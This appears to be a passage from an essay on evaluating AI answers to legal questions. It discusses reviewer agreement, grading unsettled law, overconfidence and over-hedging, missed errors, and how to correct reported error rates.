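Researchers also choose what to double-grade and which results to publish. Drozdov and colleagues' choice of questions makes sense for a test with pass-or-fail grades, but it removes many questions on which lawyers would disagree. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), three students separately annotated only ten chains of reasoning, all from one small model. Their average kappa was 0.82, which the paper describes as "almost perfect".

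Many studies publish no figure for agreement between reviewers. Nagl compares 19 studies of automatic graders for legal answers, and seven of them do not report how consistently the human graders marked. Vals AI's October 2025 study of legal research tools also gives no agreement figure.

The published figures probably overstate agreement, because a team that finds poor agreement in a pilot will often rewrite its guide and try again, and may report only the later result. Suttle and Lillis are an exception. They reported a single match in 50 and explained why. Their explanation is more useful to the next team than another high kappa would be, because it shows that the instructions for deciding where one argument ends and the next begins need rewriting.

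## What happens when the law or the grading rule allows two answers?

Reviewers can disagree about an answer because one of them made a mistake, because the grading rule does not cover the case, or because the law is unsettled. Kappa and alpha count all three as disagreement, but each cause needs a different remedy.

If the company in the New York example bought a machine, a reviewer who marks the six-year answer correct has made a mistake. Showing that reviewer the four-year limit in section 2-725 should correct the mistake.

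If the model instead gives the correct four-year limit but cites no statute, two reviewers may agree about the law and still give different grades, because their guide doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a missing citation. Legal research can't settle this, so whoever writes the guide has to choose the deduction.

If the company bought custom software, the lawyers may disagree because the law is unsettled. US courts have split on whether software counts as goods, so one lawyer can cite decisions supporting the four-year limit and another can cite decisions supporting the six-year limit. A clearer guide could specify how to grade an answer to an open question, but it couldn't settle which limit is right.

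*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) lists similar sources of disagreement among people who label legal texts: the annotators, their guidelines and the concepts they apply. Its annotators marked types of argument in court decisions, and their agreement (alpha) was about 0.95 for arguments from case law but only 0.65 to 0.76 for arguments from legal principles and values, probably because an argument from case law usually names a case.

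It is often hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from the law or the grading rule. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French law judged whether passages in court decisions applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed 66.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.33, and a third annotator decided the 339 disputed cases. The paper connects these disputes to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the "core" of a rule, where it clearly applies, and its "penumbra", where it may or may not apply. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles.

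Many of the French disputes, however, were about whether a passage stated a fact or applied the law. Better instructions might have resolved some of those, so a low kappa doesn't by itself show that the law is uncertain.

Having reviewers grade the same answers again later, as *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* did with legislative texts, can partly show whether a disagreement comes from error or from a rule that allows two answers. A lawyer who reverses a grade was probably careless or unsure the first time. A repeated grade may still be a mistake, because a lawyer who doesn't know a rule will miss it both times. Reviewers should also write down their reasons, so that someone else can check whether they disagree about a fact, a rule in the guide or a point of law.

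### The Thai bar examination study

The Thai examiners' alpha of 0.36 was mostly due to one question. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and colleagues (2026) gave 42 Thai law students and practitioners and eight language models a mock bar examination with three essay questions on partnership and company law. Each of the three examiners graded every answer to one question, without knowing that some candidates were models. The other two examiners then separately graded the answers of five candidates, so 15 answers received three grades each.

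All three examiners had the same reference answers and the same official regulation, which the Thai Bar Council issued in 2014. It sets a range of points for each combination of result and reasoning:

| Reasoning | Result matches the reference answer | Result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | No range given |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
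| Very good | 9–10 | No range given |

Under the regulation, examiners must give a correct answer with reasoning they consider unusable a lower mark than a wrong answer with good reasoning. The regulation does not define "unusable" or "good".

#### The disputed question

The question that split the examiners was whether a company had to pay the seller for 20 refrigerators that two of its former directors had bought in its name and kept. Before the purchase, the shareholders had replaced the directors and the company had registered the change, but the government had not yet published it in the Royal Gazette.

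According to the reference answer, it did. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company rely on the registered change, but section 1023/1 protects a seller who acts in good faith. A separate part of the question asked whether a purchase by the new directors bound the company, and it did.

Three candidates reached the right result in the first part without citing section 1023/1. The table shows their grades out of 10 for the whole question, along with those of the three model judges that the researchers studied most closely:

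| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A treated the failure to cite the section as decisive and gave the first answer "minimal credit". Examiner B wrote that the candidate had relied on the section implicitly. The regulation has no rule on whether a missing citation makes reasoning unusable or only slightly weaker, so it doesn't favor either view. The choice between them could decide whether a candidate qualifies, since candidates normally need 15 out of 30 points across three questions to pass.

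The examiners' alpha was −0.34, worse than chance, on the five answers to this question, and 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions. Alpha was 0.78 for the partnership question but only 0.55 for the one on shareholder meetings, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues overstate the agreement outside the disputed answers when they describe it as universal.

#### Was it only a gap in the regulation?

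Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate. The gap in the regulation can explain a low grade for the first part of the question, but not easily a total of 1 out of 10. The reference answer gives each part five points, and examiners must score each issue separately under the regulation. Section 1023/1 matters only to the first part, and examiner A's published comment on the first answer identifies no error in the second part. Examiner A may have seen a fault there, or may not have scored the two parts separately.

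The examiners and models may also have read the answers differently. The paper describes the first answer as relying on section 1023, but the published translation names only section 66, which concerns a company's purposes. On the second answer, Claude credited the candidate with an argument under section 1023/1, while Gemini noted that the candidate had not named the section. These three answers show how a gap in a grading rule can lead examiners to disagree, but mistakes may have increased the disagreement.

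#### The 26 model judges

The researchers gave 26 model judges the same 15 answers, regulation and reference answers. They counted a judge as close to examiners B and C if its average score for the three disputed answers was at least 5. Twenty-two judges were close to B and C, and three were in between.

Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to examiner A. It scored two of the answers 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5, so none of the 26 judges reproduced the minority reading. Researchers who pick a model judge by how well it agrees with most examiners would therefore probably not notice that a minority reading exists.

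The models' reading also differed somewhat from the majority's. The three in the table mostly rated the reasoning "acceptable", one level below the "good" implied by the grades from B and C. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 to 8, similar to or higher than the grades from B and C, while describing the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. It seems to have graded only the result, so a model can match the majority's grades for reasons the majority would not accept.

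These results come from 15 answers and three examiners, and the interval around the overall alpha of 0.36 includes zero. The "minority reading" is one examiner's view. Examiner A was only slightly stricter than the others on the remaining 12 answers, averaging 5.5 against 6.25 and 6.08, so general strictness does not explain the split. But a larger panel might have divided evenly, or A might still have been the only one with that reading.

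The examiners also did not practise together beforehand. The researchers chose this because they wanted to measure the disagreement between experts that also affects studies relying on only one. A short discussion of missing citations might have removed most of the examiners' disagreement.

#### Closing the gap

Other tests show several ways to write the missing rule. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions, gives its model judge the same regulation but has it score each part of a question separately and averages the results. If the first of two parts earned 1 out of 10 for a missing section and the second earned 8, the answer would receive 4.5. The judge still has to decide how much the omission matters, but it can't affect the other part's score.

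Drozdov and colleagues also remove that decision, by listing in their rubrics the authorities a correct answer must cite. An answer that omits one fails. Multiple-choice scoring, by contrast, checks only the chosen option. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examines questions from Taiwan's bar examination on which models chose the right option but cited the wrong provision. Ordinary scoring counted these answers as correct.

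Reviewers could all apply either grading rule consistently, so their agreement can't show which rule is better. A lawyer drafting a court filing needs the right section, while a seller deciding whether to demand payment may need only the right result.

### Overconfidence and over-hedging

When the law is open, an answer that presents one side as settled law is overconfident, which is a mistake even if that side isn't wrong. If the software buyer reads only that it has six years to sue, it could sue in year five and lose. The answer can still favour six years, as long as it discloses that a court could apply four.

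The opposite error is over-hedging, or presenting clear law as uncertain. For example, New York's six-year limit clearly applies to an ordinary written contract for consulting services. An answer that describes the courts as divided on this point misstates the law, even though it sounds careful.

A rubric can grade both errors if its author first establishes whether the law is settled. In this hypothetical rubric, the same statement earns points on one question and loses them on the other:

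| What the answer says | Custom software (open) | Consulting services (settled) |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is six years, without qualification | −4 | +4 |
| Courts disagree, and the limit may be four or six years | +4 | −3 |
| Limits vary, so ask a lawyer | 0 | −3 |
| Sue within four years to be safe | +2 | 0 |

#### Studies that grade expressed uncertainty

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test with 649 legal questions and 12,337 grading criteria, uses a similar standard written by Chinese legal experts. Under this standard, the model should ask for more information if a missing fact causes the uncertainty, admit the uncertainty if no further information would resolve it, and give a definite answer if the law is clear. A model asked the original New York question should therefore ask what the contract was for.

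One of the test's questions came from someone whose admirer had sent them money and later sued to get it back, claiming it was a loan. An answer earns 6 points for concluding that the claim will probably fail, though the court may order the return of some of the money. An answer loses 8 points if it accepts without question that the money was a loan. An answer that told the user they would win outright would miss the 6 points, even if the user later did.

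Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, also had lawyers write criteria for "Handling Uncertainty", although these mostly concern missing or ambiguous facts rather than unsettled law. Two experts separately checked responses to 101 legal and financial tasks against the criteria, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.589. That figure covers every kind of criterion, so it does not show how often lawyers agree that an answer is overconfident. Chen and colleagues used a model to grade the responses, and the kappa of 0.59 that Nagl lists for their test measures agreement between that model and experts.

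Other studies measure confidence without asking lawyers to grade it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 10 and defined a high-confidence error rate:

high-confidence error rate = wrong conclusions with a rating of 9 or 10 / all cases

Average confidence on cases under modern statutes ranged from 8.8 for Perplexity to 9.4 for ChatGPT, although accuracy had fallen on those cases. The measure counts confident mistakes on questions that have a right answer, so it misses overconfidence about open questions, where neither side is simply wrong. A model could also bring its rate of confident mistakes to zero by rating its confidence in every answer at 8.

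*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) comes closer to measuring over-hedging. Most of the models often answered "unknown" when asked to verify that one case had overruled another, while GPT-5 did so only 3 times in 236. The paper treats these answers as desirable, since a model should answer "unknown" when it cannot determine the answer. But the law on these questions was clear, so a user would not have received an answer that a competent lawyer could give.

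#### Which questions are open?

Reviewers can grade overconfidence only if they know that the law is unsettled. Suttle and Lillis used judges' dissents to find hard questions. A dissent is a reasonable clue, but the majority's decision may have settled the point for later cases. A model's firm statement of the majority's rule may then be justified. Conflicting decisions that no higher court has resolved are better evidence that a question is still open.

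Dissents also can't be used to measure how common open questions are. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) cites an analysis by Fischman showing that the share of appeals that are easy can't be determined from dissent rates. Judges tend to report that few of their cases are hard, but economic models predict the opposite, because parties to easy disputes should settle before a judge has to decide.

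Some legal scholars conclude that the law is moderately indeterminate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) similarly accepts that some legal arguments can be neither proved nor disproved, but argues that many questions in legal practice have definite answers once the facts and their similarity to earlier cases are settled. When reviewers disagree, someone should therefore look for conflicting authorities before excusing the split as a difference of opinion.

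### What to do when experts split

Suppose that two lawyers grade 100 answers. They both pass 80, both fail 8 and split on 12. After checking the law, they find that five of the splits were mistakes, and correcting these adds three correct answers and two wrong ones. The other seven answers each take one side of an open question. The published result depends on what the researchers do with those seven:

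| Treatment of the seven answers | Published result |
|---|---|
| A third lawyer chooses one grade for each | 10 to 17 percent wrong, depending on the lawyer |
| Keep both grades | 83 percent correct, 10 percent wrong, 7 percent disputed |
| Accept every defensible answer | 10 percent wrong |
| Drop the questions | 10 of 93 wrong, or 10.8 percent |

#### Adjudicate to one label

Adjudication is the usual choice because it corrects mistakes and leaves one grade per answer. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, an arbiter settled every disagreement by choosing one of the original labels, and could overrule the annotators even after they had agreed on a solution. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), the law students who labelled court opinions discussed the paragraphs they had marked "low confidence" and chose the final labels by majority vote.

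Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have a right answer that proper interpretation can discover. If he is right, an arbiter has a right answer to look for, which is the philosophical case for adjudication. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) describes his argument as one of the most influential replies to strong claims of legal indeterminacy.

But finding the right answer might take an appeal court, and a third reviewer may have only an hour. A court's decision can also settle the law for later cases, which the reviewer's opinion cannot do. On an open question, adjudication may therefore replace a visible disagreement with one lawyer's preference.

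#### Keep the distribution of grades

Researchers can avoid this by publishing all the grades. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports this approach with a statistical model that separates disagreement caused by ambiguous items from disagreement caused by individual annotators' habits. In its case study, much of the disagreement came from annotators' stable tendencies, including pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. The paper argues that such consistent differences make a single true label harder to defend.

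Consistency is a weaker argument in law, because a lawyer can be consistently wrong about a statute. Two or three grades are also little evidence of how the profession would divide. Researchers should correct mistakes before publishing a distribution of grades, and should not reduce it to an average. Examiners A, B and C gave the first disputed Thai answer an average of 5.3, which corresponds to "acceptable" reasoning, although none of their individual grades fell at that level.

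#### Accept several defensible answers

Under German examination law, according to Nagl, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently with weighty reasons. They may still give a weakly argued solution fewer points. They also must not penalise an error again in later steps that follow from it.

Alternative answers can be difficult to put into a rubric. Suppose one issue carries 4 points and another carries 6, but the second arises only if the candidate answers yes to the first. A candidate who defensibly answers no can earn at most 4 out of 10. Rescaling the total to 4 would let that candidate get full marks for a shorter answer. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for comparing the two paths and should personally review any defensible path that the rubric does not cover. Nobody had yet tested automatic graders on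 legal answers with alternative solutions.

Reviewers can also record that more than one grade is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare the usual forced choice with a "response set", in which a person ticks every grade they consider reasonable. They describe the difference with the equation

*O* = *F* (*E* *θ*)

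where *θ* is the distribution of the sets that people would tick if they graded carefully, *E* adds mistakes, *F* describes how people choose one grade from a set, and *O* is the distribution of grades that researchers see.

Suppose that lawyers must grade an answer either "correct" or "wrong", and nobody makes a mistake. Forty percent consider only "correct" reasonable, and the other 60 percent would accept either grade. If those who accept both always choose "correct", the grades will be unanimous. But if they always choose "wrong", that will be the majority grade, even though every lawyer considers "correct" reasonable. Two lawyers with identical opinions can also appear to disagree because they choose different grades when they consider both reasonable.

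Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on ratings of toxic online comments, not legal answers, but legal reviewers could use the same form. The reviewers would still need to grade overconfidence separately. Otherwise, an answer that tells the software buyer six years is settled law would pass, because six years is defensible.

#### Drop the question

Dropping disputed questions is the simplest solution, and it suits a test of settled law, such as the one by Drozdov and colleagues. It makes the error rate easier to interpret, because every answer counted as wrong conflicts with law that the reviewers accept.

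Dropping open questions may leave a set that no longer resembles the questions lawyers ask. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* describes the same problem in data about lawsuits, where leaving out those that ended in settlement can make the rest unrepresentative. Dropping open questions also removes the only ones on which a model can present unsettled law as settled. If a model makes 4 errors on 80 settled questions and presents the law as settled on 12 of 20 open ones, a study that drops the open questions will report an error rate of 5 percent.

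## Can reviewers agree and still be wrong?

Two reviewers who agree on every answer may both be wrong about many of them. Suppose each answer has one right grade, either "correct" or "wrong". If *d* is the share of answers on which the reviewers disagree, and *b* is the share on which both make the same mistake, then

average error rate = *d*/2 + *b*

Anyone can calculate *d* from the grades, but the grades contain no information about *b*.

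When a fourth reviewer regraded 48 answers for Magesh and colleagues, the new grades differed from the original ones on 14.6 percent of them. At least one grade was wrong in each disagreement, so the average error rate across the two sets was at least 7.3 percent. If there were only two possible grades and reviewers made mistakes independently and equally often, the rate would be about 7.9 percent, because they would rarely both be wrong on the same answer. But if both had also missed the same errors in another 10 percent of the answers, the rate would be 17.3 percent, and their agreement would still be 85.4 percent.

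More reviewers help only if their mistakes are independent. If each of three reviewers independently catches 80 percent of the wrong answers, a majority vote catches about 90 percent. If all three miss the same answers, perhaps because none of them knows the four-year limit for suing over a sale of goods, a majority vote still catches only 80 percent.

### Two studies by law professors

Two groups of law professors reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether models can answer students' questions. In *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, Ouellette, Motomura and colleagues (2025) gave three AI tools the text of a patent law casebook that two of the researchers had written. They asked each tool 185 questions, including some from their own students, and graded the answers. None of the researchers would recommend the tools to students.

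For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen contracts professors from fourteen US law schools who all taught from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, divided equally among cases and statutes, doctrine, hypothetical facts, and policy. One question was whether someone who offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

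Each professor answered ten questions that others had written, taking about three minutes for each and avoiding research where possible. Two models answered all 40 questions, with instructions to match the length of the professors' answers, usually 50 to 108 words. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. For each pair, they chose the answer they would rather give a student and could not declare a tie. They could also flag either answer as harmful to learning.

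| | Patent study | Contracts study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, NotebookLM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, NotebookLM |
| Questions | 185 | 40 |
| Method | Grade each answer | Choose the better of two answers, with an optional harm flag |
| Answers by people | None | 153, written by the professors |
| Model answers judged harmful | GPT-4o 26%, Claude 14%, NotebookLM 31% | Gemini 3.4%, NotebookLM 3.6% |
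| Other result | A further 25–32% were incomplete or had minor errors | Professors preferred the model to a colleague 75% of the time |

All sixteen contracts professors preferred the models' answers, each choosing them at least 56 percent of the time. The harm rate for the professors' own answers was 12.1 percent overall, but it ranged from 1 percent for one professor to almost 40 percent for another.

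Salinas and colleagues calculated these harm rates by averaging, across answers, the share of judges who flagged each one, so the rates are not the share of answers that contained a harmful mistake. If four professors read an answer with a serious mistake and only one flags it, the answer counts as 25 percent harmful. An answer without a flag may be sound, or the professors may not have checked it.

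#### The professors' agreement

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed more than a common liking for the models would require. The analysis covers pairs of a Gemini answer and a professor's answer that at least two judges saw. Two judges made the same choice about 77 percent of the time on policy questions, 68 percent on cases and statutes, and 65 percent on doctrine and on hypotheticals. The researchers compared these figures with a minimum,

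minimum agreement = |1 − 2*p*|

where *p* is the share of judges who chose Gemini's answer in a given pair.

Agreement can never fall below this minimum, so the comparison could not have had an unfavorable result. Agreement and the minimum both depend only on how the judges divided, and they differ only when each side has at least two judges. If four judges split three to one on a pair of answers, three of the six pairs of judges agree, and the minimum is also 50 percent. If they split two to two, only two of the six pairs agree, but the minimum is zero. Agreement exceeds the minimum only in the second case, so the comparison makes the evenly split judges look like stronger evidence of a shared standard.

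A fairer benchmark is how often two professors would agree if each independently chose Gemini 76 percent of the time, its overall win rate. That is 0.76² + 0.24², or 63.5 percent. Agreement on doctrine and hypotheticals was barely higher. On policy questions it was more than 13 points higher, which suggests that the professors shared something beyond a preference for the model. The study also provides some better evidence of this, since professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's when the other judges also thought well of the colleague's work.

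Even if the professors shared a standard, the answers they preferred could still be wrong. Salinas and colleagues asked them to consider clarity and usefulness to students as well as accuracy, and to follow their overall judgment. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that this kind of comparison suits an educational purpose but does not measure correctness against a known standard.

#### Why the results differ

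Newer models could explain much of the gap. NotebookLM's harm rate fell from 31 percent in the patent study to 3.6 percent in the contracts study, but by the time of the contracts study in August 2025 it ran largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o may also have been at a disadvantage in the patent study because, according to OpenAI, the casebook was more than twice as long as the text the model could process at once.

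The contracts questions were probably easier too. Contracts is a required first-year course at many US law schools, and the researchers avoided niche topics. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer.

The two studies also set different standards. In the contracts study, a model's answer only had to beat one that a professor wrote in three minutes, while the patent professors judged each answer on its own. The patent study included no human-written answers, so it's unclear how many quick answers by colleagues the patent professors would have considered harmful.

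Source checking may matter most for the harm rates. The patent professors graded answers against a book that two of them had written, but the contracts professors can't have had much time to look up a case. In a trial run of the contracts study, a comparison took about 45 seconds, and reading two 90-word answers at 250 words a minute takes 43 seconds. The professors often saw the same answer more than once, which saved some reading.

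If the contracts professors flagged only a quarter of the harmful answers and none of the sound ones, the models' 3.5 percent harm rate would imply a true rate of 14 percent, the same as Claude's in the patent study. But the same correction would raise the rate for the professors' own answers from 12 to 48 percent, which is hard to believe. Missed errors can therefore explain the whole gap only if the professors missed a much larger share of the harmful answers from the models than from their colleagues. Separating these explanations would require the same professors to grade the same answers under both sets of rules.

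### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

The models' writing style may have made mistakes in their answers harder for the contracts professors to see. Longer answers won more often. In a statistical model of the professors' choices, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 65 percent. A longer answer may deserve to win because it covers more law, and Salinas and colleagues do not claim that length caused the preference. The models also won more often than length and other style features predicted. Yang and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that length affects reviewers' choices, because their lawyers often switched to the weaker document once it was the longer one.

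Fluent writing can also hide a small change in meaning. Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, studied 28 assignments by students who were allowed to use AI and had been trained to check its output. In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, Alimardani describes a student who wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. In the cited source, that figure applied to "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

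Alimardani overlooked several errors like this at first, and found them only after spending hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source. A second lecturer marking in the usual way would probably have overlooked them too, and the two would have agreed. Alimardani calls it "verification drift" when people start out cautious about AI text and gradually stop checking it.

#### Knowing who wrote the answer

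Reviewers who know that a machine wrote an answer may treat it differently from a colleague's. Someone who expects invented cases will look up the citations, while someone who trusts the author may not. The patent professors had put the questions to the tools themselves, so they knew that machines had written the answers. In the contracts study, Salinas and colleagues hid who wrote each answer but left in phrases of encouragement, which people often associate with chatbots, because many professors had used them too. Hiding the author should make reviewers check both kinds of answer equally hard, though it doesn't help them find more mistakes.

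#### Old law and faulty reference answers

Reviewers who trained in the same place at the same time may share outdated knowledge. Until 2018, Indian courts had broad discretion over whether to order a party to perform a contract. An amendment then made such an order the normal remedy, subject to exceptions. Two lawyers who had learned only the old rule could both approve an answer that applies it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on ten questions about the amendment and related cases. The systems answered 50 to 70 percent of these correctly, compared with 80 to 100 percent of the questions on contract formation.

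An expert's reference answer can also mislead everyone who uses it. In 2022, India's Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. Reviewers using a reference answer written in 2023 and never updated would now agree in failing a model that described the point as uncertain. Sometimes a reviewer or participant notices the fault, as with the question that Vals AI discarded for naming the wrong jurisdiction, but faults that nobody notices go unrecorded.

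#### Unread citations and tired reviewers

Court records contain plenty of evidence that people submit citations they haven't read. By June 9, 2026, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions in cases involving invented AI content listed 1,598 decisions, according to Law Gazette (2026). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. These totals show that the risk of court sanctions doesn't make everyone look up the cases they cite. They are not failure rates, because they leave out the filings that someone checked properly, and some of the filers were not lawyers.

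Checking is also becoming more work. *Legal Hallucination*, which compares eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 drafting prompts, reports that newer models cite more cases per document, and that these cases are less familiar. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time will have to leave more cases unread.

Encountering fabricated citations may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students on how often they checked citations. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. These ratings are self-reported, and the survey can't establish whether the checking or the encounters came first, because students who check more will also find more fabrications.

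Neither professor study measured fatigue, although the contracts professors judged 150 to 200 pairs each, which Salinas and colleagues expected to take about two hours. A University of Minnesota trial with about 100 law students offers indirect evidence. At the end of a long series of tasks, the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Gemini, and many of the memos became slightly worse. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when rushed or mentally tired. If all reviewers grade in the same order, they will be most tired when they reach the same answers, so organisers should shuffle the order for each reviewer.

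### How often do reviewers catch errors?

Researchers can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by having them review material with known errors. Such experiments with lawyers reviewing model answers are hard to find. The closest legal evidence concerns court filings.

In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had ruled against a defendant by default. They found that 37 had errors that should have required an amended filing, and four had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed after the time limit. Court attorneys have only a few minutes per case to check about a dozen requirements.

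The audit shows how many errors can remain in work that a legally trained reviewer has approved. Because it covered only cases that had passed, it can't tell us what share of defective filings the court caught.

Worledge and colleagues then had 66 law students review cases for up to ten minutes each. Students who could see an AI assistant's recommendations, with quotations from the filings, were 5.6 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those who could not. On requirements that required a lot of document searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 53 percent. This suggests that many of the unaided students' mistakes came from failing to find the relevant page, not from misunderstanding the law. The website also marked requirements as satisfied if a student had not reached them, so students who ran out of time automatically missed any defects in those requirements.

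Experts in other fields miss many planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They also often recognised a problem without changing their own rating. A legal reviewer might similarly doubt a citation but still mark the answer correct, so a grading form should include a space for doubts.

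Omissions seem especially hard to catch without the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed clinical notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. A lawyer who grades the New York answer without research is in a similar position, because nothing in the answer shows that the limit for goods is missing.

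A checklist may help reviewers find errors they would otherwise miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), practising scientists reviewed model answers in their own fields. They readily noticed incorrect and incomplete statements but overlooked some subtle hallucinations and citation errors, which a structured list of error types appeared to help them find.

Software can catch more citation errors, but it also raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5, working as an agent that could take several steps to check each excerpt, caught 84.4 percent of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 55 percent. These two figures imply that only about 41 percent of its flags were right. A reviewer could still use such a tool to decide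 which citations to check first.

A high overall catch rate can hide a complete failure on one type of error. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), an automatic grader caught 91 percent of the faults planted in the work of medical AI agents but accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Two copies of that grader would agree perfectly and both miss those 38 cases. A rule-based checker caught 71 percent of all faults and a majority vote of model judges caught 87 percent, but the two combined caught 97 percent.

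Legal reviewers could copy this by using different methods. One could open every citation in the answer while the other researches the question before reading it. They may agree less often than two reviewers who use the same method, but they are less likely to miss the same error.

### Correcting an error rate

Missed errors lower a reported error rate, and false alarms raise it. If *e* is the true share of wrong answers, *c* is the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch, and *a* is the share of correct answers that they wrongly fail, then the reported rate *r* is

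*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *a*

Suppose that 10 percent of answers are wrong, and that reviewers reject 80 percent of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they reject 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Their reported error rate of 12.5 percent is close to the true rate of 10 percent, but more than a third of the answers they rejected were correct.

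How often two such reviewers agree depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 88 percent of the answers, with a kappa of 0.46. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every answer and kappa is 1. Either way, each reviewer misgrades 6.5 percent of the answers and reports the same 12.5 percent.

The direction of the distortion depends on the true rate:

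| True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

When a model makes very few errors, most of the errors reviewers report are false alarms. The reported error rates are closer together than the true ones, because each true difference is multiplied by *c* − *a*, here 0.75.

Reviewers can even rank two models in the wrong order if one model's fluent writing hides its errors. Suppose a second model is wrong 12 percent of the time, but its answers are so fluent that reviewers catch only 60 percent of its errors. They will report an error rate of 11.6 percent for it and 12.5 percent for the first model, although the first is more accurate.

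Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

*e* = (*r* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

In the example, this is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true rate. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It corrects only the overall rate, so it cannot identify which answers the reviewers graded wrongly. It can also produce a negative number if the reported rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate, which means at least one input is inaccurate.

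#### The cost in precision

Dividing by *c* − *a* also magnifies random error. If reviewers fail 25 of 200 unrelated answers, the reported rate of 12.5 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4.6 points. Correcting the rate widens the margin to 6.1 points, even if *c* and *a* are known exactly. Bringing the margin back to 4.6 points would take about 1.8 times as many answers.

In practice, *c* and *a* are estimates too. If V stands for the variance of each estimate, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

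√[V(*r*) + *e*² V(*c*) + (1 − *e*)² V(*a*)] / (*c* − *a*)

Suppose the organisers estimate *c* from 40 wrong test answers and *a* from 40 correct ones. The margin grows to about 10 points, so the corrected estimate of 10 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 20 percent. Using 160 correct test answers reduces the margin to 7.5 points, while using 160 wrong ones hardly changes it. When most answers are correct, a small mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them, so organisers gain more precision by adding correct test answers than by planting more errors.

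#### Building the test answers

To estimate *c* and *a*, organisers mix answers with known grades into the ordinary ones without telling reviewers which they are. For the New York question, they could start with a complete and correct answer and make copies that cite section 214 or an invented case, or that leave out the limit for goods. They should base the planted errors on real ones, as Liu and colleagues did with hallucinated citations from court filings.

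Planted errors may still be too easy to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested a model judge that scored 0.939 when distinguishing sound clinical notes from notes with constructed false statements, but only 0.827 on errors that physicians had curated. If lawyers also find constructed errors easier, planted errors will exaggerate their catch rate, and the corrected error rate will be too low. Organisers can guard against this by checking every claim in a random sample of ordinary answers against its source, as Alimardani did. This takes much longer, but it finds errors that models actually make.

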